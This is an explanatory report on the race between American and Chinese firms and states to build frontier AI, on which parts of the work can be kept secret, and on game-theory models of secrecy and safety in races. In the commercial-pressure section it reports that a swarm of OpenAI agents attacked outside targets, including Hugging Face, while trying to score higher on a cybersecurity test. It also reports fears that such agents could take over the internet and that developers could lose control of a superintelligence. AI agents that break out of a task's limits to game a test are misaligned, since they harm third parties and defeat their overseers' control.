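# The race between states and firms to build frontier AI, and whether secrecy keeps followers behind

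## Who is racing, and what they could keep secret

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Such a system can write text and software, solve mathematical problems and carry out tasks on a computer, whereas older AI programs each did one job. A few companies in the United States and a larger number in China compete to build the best systems. Chatham House, a British policy institute, calls national security a pressing reason for most countries to invest in AI at home, and finds that reasoning in both American and Chinese policy.

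This competition raises the questions of whether each state must build its own frontier AI and whether secrecy keeps followers behind. The answers depend on each other. A country that will have its rival's capability within months, whatever the rival does to prevent it, seems to have less to fear from coming second, unless a lead of a few months is decisive. A leader whose work leaks that fast also gains less from coming first.

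### The racers

The leader in this race is the developer or country with the most capable system, and a follower is one behind it. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three companies competing for first place, all American: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI also build models. China has more developers, and they are harder to map. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, names seven leading ones: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu (also called Z.ai). Gul's longer list includes ByteDance, Huawei, the phone maker Xiaomi and Meituan, a food-delivery company that trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by about half a year.

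American firms mostly keep their best models on their own servers and sell access. Most of the Chinese firms release open-weight models, which anyone may download and run.

The two governments mainly act on these firms from outside. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, as The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* recounts. China's current Five-Year Plan lists AI first among its "frontier technologies", ahead of quantum computing and fusion. It is debatable how private the Chinese firms are. CNAS holds that the Communist Party has erased the boundary between state, army and business, while Gul describes companies that compete as fiercely with one another as with the Americans. Chinese officials may also be becoming less supportive of openness. CNAS (2026) relayed a Reuters report from the summer of 2026 that the Commerce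 Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, possibly by banning their public release.

Every other country depends to some degree on the United States and China. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) call these two "producer states" and the rest "dependent states". Foreign users felt that dependence in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody.

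Many governments want their own AI as insurance, but wanting it does not mean they are racing for the frontier. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counted 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries by the middle of 2026, up from one in January 2023. Four in five of the newest projects concern data centres and access to computing power. About 40 per cent of the projects that produce models train them from scratch, and all of those models are far behind the frontier. Most of the others adapt a foreign open-weight model. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* finds that only a handful of countries have the computing power, data, talent and capital to do better.

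### Why it is unlike a weapons programme

Toner (2026) said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that frontier AI comes entirely from private industry, unlike earlier technologies of the same strategic importance, which came from the US government and firms close to it. Toner added that neither Congress nor the executive branch sees much of the work. Toner heads a Georgetown University centre on technology and security and used to sit on OpenAI's board.

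The money is also private. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), puts American private investment in AI at more than $100 billion in 2024. In 2025, the largest cloud companies spent several times that on AI infrastructure, while the US defence department's entire budget for research, development and testing was about $140 billion.

Unlike a weapons laboratory, which has one customer and no need to advertise, an AI company has to sell its product. It therefore lets anybody, including a rival's engineers, pay to use a very good model, though not always its best. It also hires in an open labour market, and its researchers often come from universities, where people publish. AI research is published in both the United States and China. *Research and Development*, from Stanford University's institute for AI (HAI), finds China ahead in the volume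 and citation of AI papers and the United States ahead in notable models, with 59 in 2025 to China's 35.

AI firms still keep many secrets, often for reasons that have nothing to do with states. OpenAI has the same commercial reason to hide a training method from Anthropic as from Moonshot, so it is hard to infer national strategy from what a firm publishes.

### What goes into a model, what comes out, and what can stay hidden

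A model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how strongly the units of an artificial neural network act on one another. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 experts, describes how developers set them. They first collect and clean a huge body of text and other data. In pre-training, they run this data through the network for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. In post-training, they refine the model using smaller, carefully chosen datasets and rewards for good answers. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

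The inputs to a frontier model are compute (chips and computing time), data, methods and skilled staff. Developers use them to produce the model's weights, which later generate the answers that customers see.

**Compute** is the hardest of these to hide. Data centres are large and chip companies report their sales, so outsiders can make a fair estimate of how much each developer has. *Leading AI companies*, by the research group Epoch AI, does this for the computing power that each leading developer owns or rents. Chips also can't be copied like files. Toner notes that stolen chip designs are of limited use without access to the most advanced factories, nearly all of which belong to the Taiwanese company TSMC. A follower therefore has to buy chips, make them or rent them. Moonshot rents, much of it abroad, and *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*,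 in The Business Times, describes a US rule of 19 November 2026 that restricts this. *China's AI runs on American chips*, by 80,000 Hours, estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power.

**Data** is easy to keep private, and many developers say little about theirs. Some of it comes from the public internet, where rivals can collect it too. The data a company has paid for or produced itself is more valuable, such as example answers written by experts and large sets of human ratings comparing one output with another. A rival who obtains this data avoids the work of producing it but still has to train a model.

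**Methods** that a developer keeps unpublished are called algorithmic secrets. They include the design of the network, the order of the training steps, practical know-how, and ideas nobody has tried yet. They give more capability for the same compute. They are hard to protect because they are small. Toner observes that one may fit into a single sentence, which a spy could steal from an internal chat. A rival may also find them without spying. Pruet and colleagues point out that anyone clever enough can rediscover a secret about how the physical world works, and they count algorithms among such secrets.

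**Skilled staff** know these methods. A company can forbid them to disclose particular facts, but *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that no contract stops people from using their general skill and judgment in their next job. A rival who hires a good researcher gets both the know-how and someone who can apply it. To prevent this, a state would have to keep foreigners out or stop its own people from leaving. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that blocking every means of espionage could take years and deprive a country of the multinational talent its companies depend on.

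**Weights** are the most valuable thing to steal. They are stored in a file of perhaps several terabytes, which makes theft awkward but possible. Whoever has the file has the model's full capability without the team, the months of work or the training bill, and can modify the model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) says that a thief could remove the safeguards and distribute the altered model, and that such a theft might erase years of technological advantage. That may be right for a country with no AI industry, but a Chinese developer half a year behind would gain only about half a year, and the gain would shrink as the stolen model aged. The thief would also need chips to run the model. Open-weight models do not need to be stolen, because their developers have already released the files and cannot recall them.

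**Outputs** cannot be hidden from the people who pay for them. A competitor can open accounts, ask the model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers. Training a model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation. Developers routinely do this with their own models, and Google makes its cheap Gemini Flash models this way. A rival gets mostly training data from distillation. Toner stresses that distillation cannot copy a whole model; it lets a developer speed up or skip parts of its own training. Because it needs a stronger model to learn from, distillation alone cannot put a follower ahead of the leader.

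### Two kinds of secrecy

Secrecy of methods means hiding how a system is built so that others cannot copy it. For example, Stanford HAI reports that frontier companies have stopped disclosing how many parameters, or weights, their models have, which deprives outsiders of a clue to how the models were built. Anyone can still use those models and test how good they are.

Secrecy of progress means hiding how far one has got, so that others cannot tell who is ahead. In July 2025 an experimental, unreleased OpenAI model solved five of the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal result. Outsiders knew of it because OpenAI chose to tell them. In the United States, as Toner complained to the senators, companies largely decide what the public and the government learn about the speed of AI progress.

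Keeping methods secret affects a follower's speed, because engineers who lack a method must find it themselves or do without, even when everybody knows who is ahead. Keeping capabilities secret mainly affects what rivals believe, although news that something is possible can also show a follower what to work on. People who cannot see the other side's position may relax, or they may assume the worst. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, thought it "quite possible" that China privately holds very good models. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* describes the same suspicion of a hidden Chinese advantage, despite a year of tests that indicated otherwise. Estimates of compute do not settle the question, because they give the number of chips but not what the chips have produced. Pruet and colleagues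 think that an advance made inside a small data centre may be practically invisible from outside.

Secrecy about progress also matters to any agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries in which one might secretly continue. The danger is that the other country fails to notice in time, and this danger would remain even if both knew all the same methods.

Writers on AI policy have made similar distinctions. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* distinguishes openness about source code, science and data from openness about capabilities and goals, and a post from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, divides information into technical and strategic. A company can be open in one respect and closed in the other. It might publish all its test scores without disclosing its training methods,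 or release the weights of one model while keeping a better one unreleased.

### Being behind, and catching up

Diffusion is the spread of a capability from the first developer to others, by any route. Theft is one route, and so are published papers, open weights, distillation and a researcher's change of employer. (Gul and others also use the word for the spread of AI through a country's economy, which is a separate matter.)

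Lag is how long ago the leader first had the capability that the follower has now. If the best Chinese model in December does as well as the best American model did in June, the lag is six months. Analysts usually estimate lag from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). These comparisons mostly cover models that outsiders can test, so the measured lag is too short if the leader is keeping a stronger model in-house, and too long if the follower is.

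Catch-up time is how long a follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped, and it can differ from the follower's current lag. In Gan's main scenario, the follower is six months behind but takes twelve months to catch up with a leader that has halted. Much of the follower's earlier progress came from the leader by diffusion, which diminishes as the gap closes, until the follower has only its own, slower research to rely on. If the follower has as much compute as the leader and the same six-month lag, the catch-up time falls to 4.4 months. The six and twelve months are judgments that Gan took from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not measurements.

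The difference matters to anyone who wants the leader to slow down. In a passage that Qian quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as their companies' lead over China's. For a complete halt, the relevant margin is the catch-up time. Whether that is closer to four months or twelve depends on how much progress a follower makes on its own.

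## The reasons states and firms give for racing

Amodei's rule, that the United States can slow down only by the length of its lead, assumes that falling behind China would be a disaster. Many officials and executives believe this and have explained why. Their statements are the main public evidence of why states and firms race, but most of these officials and executives have something to gain from being believed.

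### The argument for racing

Supporters of racing seldom set out the whole argument. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, identify the assumptions behind it, although they oppose racing themselves. With what politicians and executives have added since, it runs roughly like this:

1. Sufficiently advanced AI may give the first state that has it a decisive military advantage, so that no other state could resist it.
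2. No state can trust its rivals to hold back from building such a system.
3. A state that has lost the lead at that point cannot win it back.
4. Each state that is able to must therefore build its own system, and build it first.

The first premise usually concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Katzke and Futerman, said it would give a military advantage comparable to that of nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman point out that military capability would have to jump suddenly, because rivals could match a gradual improvement with their own. The AI would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, which rests on a country's ability to strike back after an attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes fears that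 AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that nothing gets through. It also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures would frustrate even a superintelligence, though neither view can be tested yet.

Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, that the United States and China would both rationally keep developing AI because it has so much economic and military value. Opponents of AI laws in the United States had argued that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down, an argument Amodei called "absolutely correct".

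Diffusion threatens the third premise, unless the leader can make its advantage permanent before followers catch up. Some officials think it can. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September 2026 that there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won the AI race, and that even America's large defence budget would not protect it (Bloomberg, *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*).

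The conclusion also combines two aims that a country can hold separately. A country that fears a rival gaining a decisive advantage has to be first, but one that fears being cut off from foreign AI only needs a good enough system of its own. A government can also want to lead in technology generally without committing to a race for superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman thought in 2024 that most policymakers in Washington still held this milder view, although a congressional commission had just recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

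### The security dilemma

A state that arms itself for protection makes its neighbours less safe. They cannot be sure that its weapons are for defence, so they arm too, and the first state then feels less safe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. It can produce an arms race between countries that only want to be left alone. Robert Jervis wrote the classic analysis in 1978, and Katzke and Futerman build on it.

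AI makes the dilemma worse because the same model can be used for both defence and attack. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, to selected partners so they could repair their own software. Firefox's makers then fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had set up a Gatling gun. Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, wrote in September that "certain nations and organizations" could now find weaknesses on a large scale and carry out complex hacking, and that this endangered China's critical infrastructure.

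American precautions against China look just as threatening to Beijing. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society says in KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) that each country wants to stop the other from gaining a technological chokepoint over it. Lee asks what cooperation on safety could look like while the United States restricts China's access to chips.

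Uncertainty about who is ahead adds to the fear. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments could each believe they would win a war. Secrecy about progress would make this mistake more likely.

The security dilemma explains a race only between states that mainly want safety. If one wants to dominate the other, reassurance will not end the race. In the AI race, each side has given the other grounds for suspicion. Anthropic's paper describes the Chinese Communist Party as wanting AI for repression and for overtaking the American military. Amodei wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and Katzke and Futerman expect Chinese and Russian planners to take that phrase seriously.

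### Commercial pressure, and the firms' use of the security argument

AI companies would be racing even if their governments were on good terms. The Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, even though both would be better off if they cooperated. A company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to the others.

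Many people inside these companies dislike the position they are in. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents, trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, attacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI paused its model training, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt. That month more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", according to Fortune (2026). They asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary.

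The same firms have used the security argument for years. After the Paris AI summit of 2025, Anthropic urged democracies to lead in AI so that authoritarian countries could not use it for global military dominance. Altman told a Senate hearing in 2025 that the United States needed sensible regulation that "does not slow us down". In the essay *Las empresas de IA antiestadounidenses de Estados Unidos* ("The United States' anti-American AI companies"), Wang and Bequelin observe that almost every serious proposal to restrain these firms meets the objection that it would help China. They accept that the world would be more censored and more closely watched if Beijing dominated AI. But they think legal accountability can help American firms win, because hospitals, schools and armies want systems they can trust.

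A company that wants fewer rules or fewer foreign competitors has a reason to bring up China whether or not it fears it. The argument may still be true, but because of this motive, five companies making it don't amount to five independent pieces of evidence.

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May, is the fullest argument for racing from any firm. It describes two possible worlds in 2028. In one, the United States has tightened its chip controls and stopped Chinese firms from distilling American models, and American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, the United States has done neither, and Chinese models are level or only a few months behind. China then gains the advantage by putting AI to use faster in its economy and army and by selling it cheaply abroad.

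Anthropic argues that the gap matters because a state could field a new AI capability, such as coordinating a swarm of drones, in "weeks, not years". It says AI would also speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, so a lead in AI would extend to other technologies. If a Chinese firm had built a model like Mythos first, it argues, the Chinese state could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anybody else had such a model. Anthropic also argues that a close race is bad for safety, since firms would release models with less testing and governments would hesitate to regulate.

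However, the paper warns against the word "race" because there may be no finish line after which one side has conclusively won. This is in tension with the idea of a decisive advantage. If the contest never ends, being behind in 2028 is a disadvantage but not a final defeat.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied with *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, in the newsletter ChinAI. His main objection concerns speed, because the more than ten general-purpose technologies he has studied took a long time to spread through economies and armies. Electricity changed armies over decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics, and less through dramatic new weapons. Ding also doubts that China would adopt AI faster than the United States. Although China has strong cloud companies, its businesses use cloud computing at half the American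 rate.

If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, the case for hurrying looks much weaker. A few months' lead in 2028 would matter little, and chip controls would have time to backfire by pushing China to build its own supply. Ding adds that Anthropic has moved its dates before. In January 2025, Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027.

Ding is most convincing about armies, which have to buy equipment, retrain soldiers and change plans before a new technology is much use. He is less convincing about hacking, where a model that finds a flaw can be useful the same day. He accepts part of Anthropic's point about Mythos because Chinese rules may require firms to report software flaws to the state, though he notes that the rules are unclear about who must report what. He also accepts that AI could spread faster than electricity did if it starts to improve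 itself. Four months after the paper, Amodei wrote that this self-improvement had begun.

### The exchange of September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly behaved group of agents might do. Amodei feared that such a group could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

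The essay does not ask for a halt. It proposes that firms take enough time to make each model safe and let outsiders confirm it, in three steps:

- Each company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
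- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China, while taking the difficulty of checking compliance seriously.

The size of the United States' lead over China limits how much it can slow down. Amodei therefore wanted the country to keep its restrictions on chip sales, to give it more room to do so.

Rival companies agreed with Amodei within a day or so. "Dario is right," wrote Elon Musk, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development*. Altman promised that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators too, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that the essay's direction was right but the details still had to be settled. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Amodei wanted the government to relax its competition rules so that firms could coordinate, while Altman saw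 no need to wait for that. The investor David Sacks questioned Amodei's motives.

President Trump rejected the idea the next day. Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, report from Ireland that he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the warnings and said, "whoever wins AI wins." On 14 September he wrote on Truth Social that AI needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president. He described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China, and in a second post he said the United States was leading every other country "by a lot", as Republic World's *'WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!'* recounts. Under Amodei's rule, a large lead makes it possible to slow down, but Trump treated it as a reason not to.

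Bessent responded to the essay a few days later, at a House committee hearing. FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* reports that he told lawmakers the AI companies wanted to slow down in return for an exemption from liability, and that Congress should refuse. Amodei had instead asked for a narrow waiver from competition law for conversations about safety, though OpenAI had earlier supported an Illinois bill to limit liability. At the same hearing, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*, Bessent said it mattered whether "the good guys or the bad guys" had the technology.

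China's replies mostly concerned the chip restrictions. The state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Amodei had presented the restrictions as a way to make a slowdown possible, but the newspaper took them to be the essay's purpose. A Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, complained of fearmongering and vicious competition. The Commerce Ministry answered a different American charge, that Chinese firms had maliciously distilled American models. It called the charge groundless and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly, KPBS reports.

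These statements are better evidence of what the speakers wanted from their listeners than of their motives. Bessent's statements changed with the occasion. He made his remark about "no day after tomorrow" four days before Amodei's essay, and Bloomberg thought it was aimed at Americans who object to data centres near their homes. International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026) reports that by 3 October he was criticising "alarmism" and calling safe development and more cooperation with China desirable. He may have believed all of it, but no single remark shows how much risk he would accept to stay ahead.

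Statements that go against a speaker's interest deserve more weight, and so do actions that require a sacrifice. OpenAI, for example, paused the training of its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, for a little over two weeks. A leading company's call for everyone to slow down is weaker evidence, because a collective slowdown could also preserve that company's lead. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice commercial advantage or the American lead.

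Even insincere statements can affect the race, because officials in Beijing must decide how seriously to take an American president who says that the winner of AI wins everything.

### The case against racing

Katzke and Futerman accept the premises of the argument for racing, for the sake of discussion, and draw the opposite conclusion. If superintelligence would let one state overpower all the others, a nuclear-armed rival would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres. The developers might also lose control of the system, because the sudden leap in its abilities would leave them little time to learn how to control it. That would be catastrophic if the system could defeat every army. If they kept control, the few people in charge would have a decisive advantage over their own country too, so an American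 victory might end the democracy it was supposed to protect.

Secrecy does not solve the problem. If spies can steal the work, rivals keep pace and the leader gains little by racing, but if the work is secure, rivals who see themselves losing have more reason to attack. The leader could avoid both outcomes only by also hiding its progress, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that such a large project could stay hidden, given its energy use, buildings and supply chains.

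They conclude that the United States and China are in a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does and races only because it expects the other to. In their example, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control of it, and that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore builds, but it would hold back if it put the chance of China going ahead below 10 per cent. The decision depends on what Americans believe about Chinese intentions, so inspections that made those beliefs more accurate could change it.

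Inspection is the weak point, because a superintelligence project has become harder to tell apart from civilian AI. Katzke and Futerman expected this to be easy, but in 2026 the companies with the most advanced AI sell it to the public and also use it to build better models.

Rendall and colleagues list three slightly different dangers: losing the race, starting a war, and losing control of AI. They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a rival would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and a government is unlikely to risk nuclear war over another country's seemingly harmless research. That could change if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, or if a race worsened a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to improve AI safety, alone and with others, and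 to avoid provoking a race that China may not yet have joined.

Some scholars question whether there is a race at all. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh titled his 2026 book chapter on the race's rhetoric and reality *The most dangerous fiction*. Rendall and colleagues cite a related paper of his for their view that a race "narrative" has taken hold in the United States. If states race mainly because they expect others to, a false belief that there is a race can start one. An American government that wrongly believes China is racing will speed up, which gives China a real reason to do the same.

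### What China is after

Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German institute that studies China, likewise thinks the Chinese leadership has so far preferred to put AI to practical use. She was introducing an essay by the Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di contrasts an American quest for "the singularity", when machines surpass people, with China's "AI plus" policy of specialised systems that bring returns in ordinary industries.

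Di still describes a competition. He wants China to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to persuade as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI, and he compares this to Mao's strategy of surrounding the cities from the countryside. Anthropic also takes "AI plus" seriously, but as a threat, because a country that uses slightly worse AI much more widely might come out ahead.

This evidence has limits. A government whose firms are short of advanced chips has good reason to prefer practical uses, and it might change its mind if they had more chips. Chinese companies also chase the frontier whatever China's leaders prefer. Still, the evidence weakens the second premise of the argument for racing, that China would press on to superintelligence if America slowed down. Supporting that premise requires evidence about China's plans, and AI's high place in the Five-Year Plan is not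 enough because the plan could refer to AI in factories.

### Why other countries want their own

Countries other than America and China mostly fear losing access to frontier AI. The Economist's *How to make AI safe—and free of America and China* predicts that both governments will restrict their models for economic and strategic reasons, just as Washington has used its allies' military dependence as leverage and Beijing has used its rare-earth exports. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, asks whether a country's factories would still run if America cut it off. The worry is reasonable, since a licence rule led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026.

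The Economist thinks a state-backed attempt to catch up with the American frontier would be doomed. OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised well over $100 billion, and governments have a poor record with risky research. Few people now remember Quaero, a rival to Google that France and Germany announced in 2005. The Economist recommends data centres instead. A country that has them can run AI on its own sensitive data and switch to an open-weight model if it loses access to the best models.

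Most government-backed projects already follow this advice. Such a fallback is much cheaper than being first, but it is only as good as the open-weight models that others release, so it would be worth less if China stopped releasing them.

### How large a lead would be enough?

Some people in Washington wanted the United States to tighten controls on China first and slow down once it was far enough ahead. Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, asked some of them how large that lead would have to be, and none had a clear answer. She thought the policies implied that the larger the lead, the better.

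Anthropic's paper says that the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would be "enormously advantageous". Amodei's essay says that "an extra year or two" for safety research, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. By his own rule, that would require a lead of the same length, which is two to four times the present one. Amodei does not draw that conclusion. In a passage that Qian quotes, he wants the lead to be "as large as possible", a target that can never be reached. Anthropic presents its 12 to 24 months as a policy aim and does not promise to slow down once it has that lead.

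Qian is right that nobody has named a lead that would satisfy them. She attributes this more to anxiety than to measurement. When tests show China behind, people point to something else in which it seems strong, such as talent, electricity or data, and Qian answers each point. Of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity cannot replace the chips it lacks. Chinese and American firms train their models largely on the same, mostly Western, internet. Trump's replies support her view, since he thought the lead was large and still saw no room to slow down.

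Another, better excuse for the silence is that estimates of the catch-up time vary widely, and the effect of a slowdown short of a halt depends on how much Chinese firms would slow down too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not closely follow American work. By that estimate, if American firms held each new model back for six months, Chinese firms would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap would stay roughly the same. Limiting American firms' computing power would reduce their lead but probably not eliminate it. If these estimates are right, the United States could slow down by more than its present lead without being overtaken, and Amodei's rule is too strict.

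## Models of what racers do when they can or cannot see each other

Americans can estimate their lead over China because companies in both countries release models that outsiders can test. If the companies hid their progress, the race might become more dangerous or calmer. Economists and political scientists have studied this question with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. They look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice.

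Such models can show which conclusions follow from which assumptions. They are not evidence of how governments behave, and their numbers are illustrative. The models in this section also leave out the know-how that flows from a leader to its followers.

### How much safety to give up

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team can move faster by taking fewer precautions. The model has these parts:

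- **Capability**, *c*, is how good a team is at building AI. It is a random number between 0 and μ.
- **Safety**, *s*, is the team's only choice. It runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution).
- **The winner** is the team with the highest *c* − *s*. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- **Enmity**, *e*, is how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

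Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, their enmity is 0.5, and the leader is ahead by 0.1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the follower could win by choosing slightly less than 0.5. That gamble is worth almost 0.5 to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth only 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. The follower would therefore undercut the leader, so the leader must take fewer precautions to stay in front.

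The undercutting ends when the leader's safety falls to Δ/*e*, where Δ is the size of the lead. Here that is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. The follower could now win only by cutting its own safety to 0.1, which is worth no more to it than letting the leader win. The leader therefore wins, with an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If the lead were 0.4, the leader could choose a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster would be 20 per cent. With a lead of 0.5 or more, it could take every precaution.

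The danger comes from a close race that both teams know is close. If each team knows only its own capability, a strong team expects to win and so is careful, while a weak team takes risks. The more capable team still wins, so a disaster is likely only when both are weak. If teams do not know even their own capabilities, they all choose the same level of safety. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

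Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams, enmity and μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, μ = 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1, μ = 3 | 40% | 50% | 54% |

With two bitter rivals and a wide range of capabilities, publishing each team's capability doubles the risk. As the range widens, the two teams are less likely to be close together, but the chance that both are weak falls faster. With milder rivals and a narrower range, publication makes the race safer, because a weak team that can see it is well behind has less reason to take risks. With five bitter rivals, the risk is high whatever they know.

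According to the paper's abstract, the danger increases the more teams know about each other. The formulas fully support this only in comparison with complete ignorance, and no AI company is completely ignorant any longer. Whether a company that knows its own strength should reveal it depends on the enmity and μ.

The case for secrecy also depends on each team choosing its safety level once, with no way to make a deal. Armstrong and colleagues concede in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and therefore to reach agreements.

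### When the better team can lose

In that model the team with the highest *c* − *s* always wins, but real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the model and change this rule for two competing states. The chance that the state in front wins is

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × *gap*)),

where *gap* is the difference between the two states' values of *c* − *s*, and *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a gap of 0.2, the state in front wins 55 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 73 per cent if *m* is 5, and 98 per cent if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, luck disappears and the results become those of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman.

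Both papers find that states which know nothing about capabilities, even their own, are at least as safe as states which know only their own. Both also find that publishing capabilities can add to the danger when enmity is high and the race is decisive. They differ about races in which luck plays a larger part, where Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge even between bitter rivals. In their main example (an enmity of 0.9 and μ of 1.44), the safer of the two changes at an *m* of about 6, where a state that leads by 0.2 wins about 77 per cent of the time.

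When states publish their capabilities, those that discover they are far apart compete less, but those that discover they are close cut corners to win. If luck plays a larger part in the race, cutting corners adds little to a state's chance of winning, so two states that know they are level soon become more careful. If capabilities are private, a weak state has a reason to take risks however strong its rival really is, and luck makes the weak state more likely to win.

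Making capabilities public does little harm in this example even when luck plays no part. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues then give about a 49 per cent chance of disaster whether capabilities are public or private.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", apparently hoping that the Americans would give up. The Americans did not know the real number, believed they were far behind and built missiles as fast as they could. In 1961 they learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles, while they had 40. The case fits the model but does not test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose it as an illustration.

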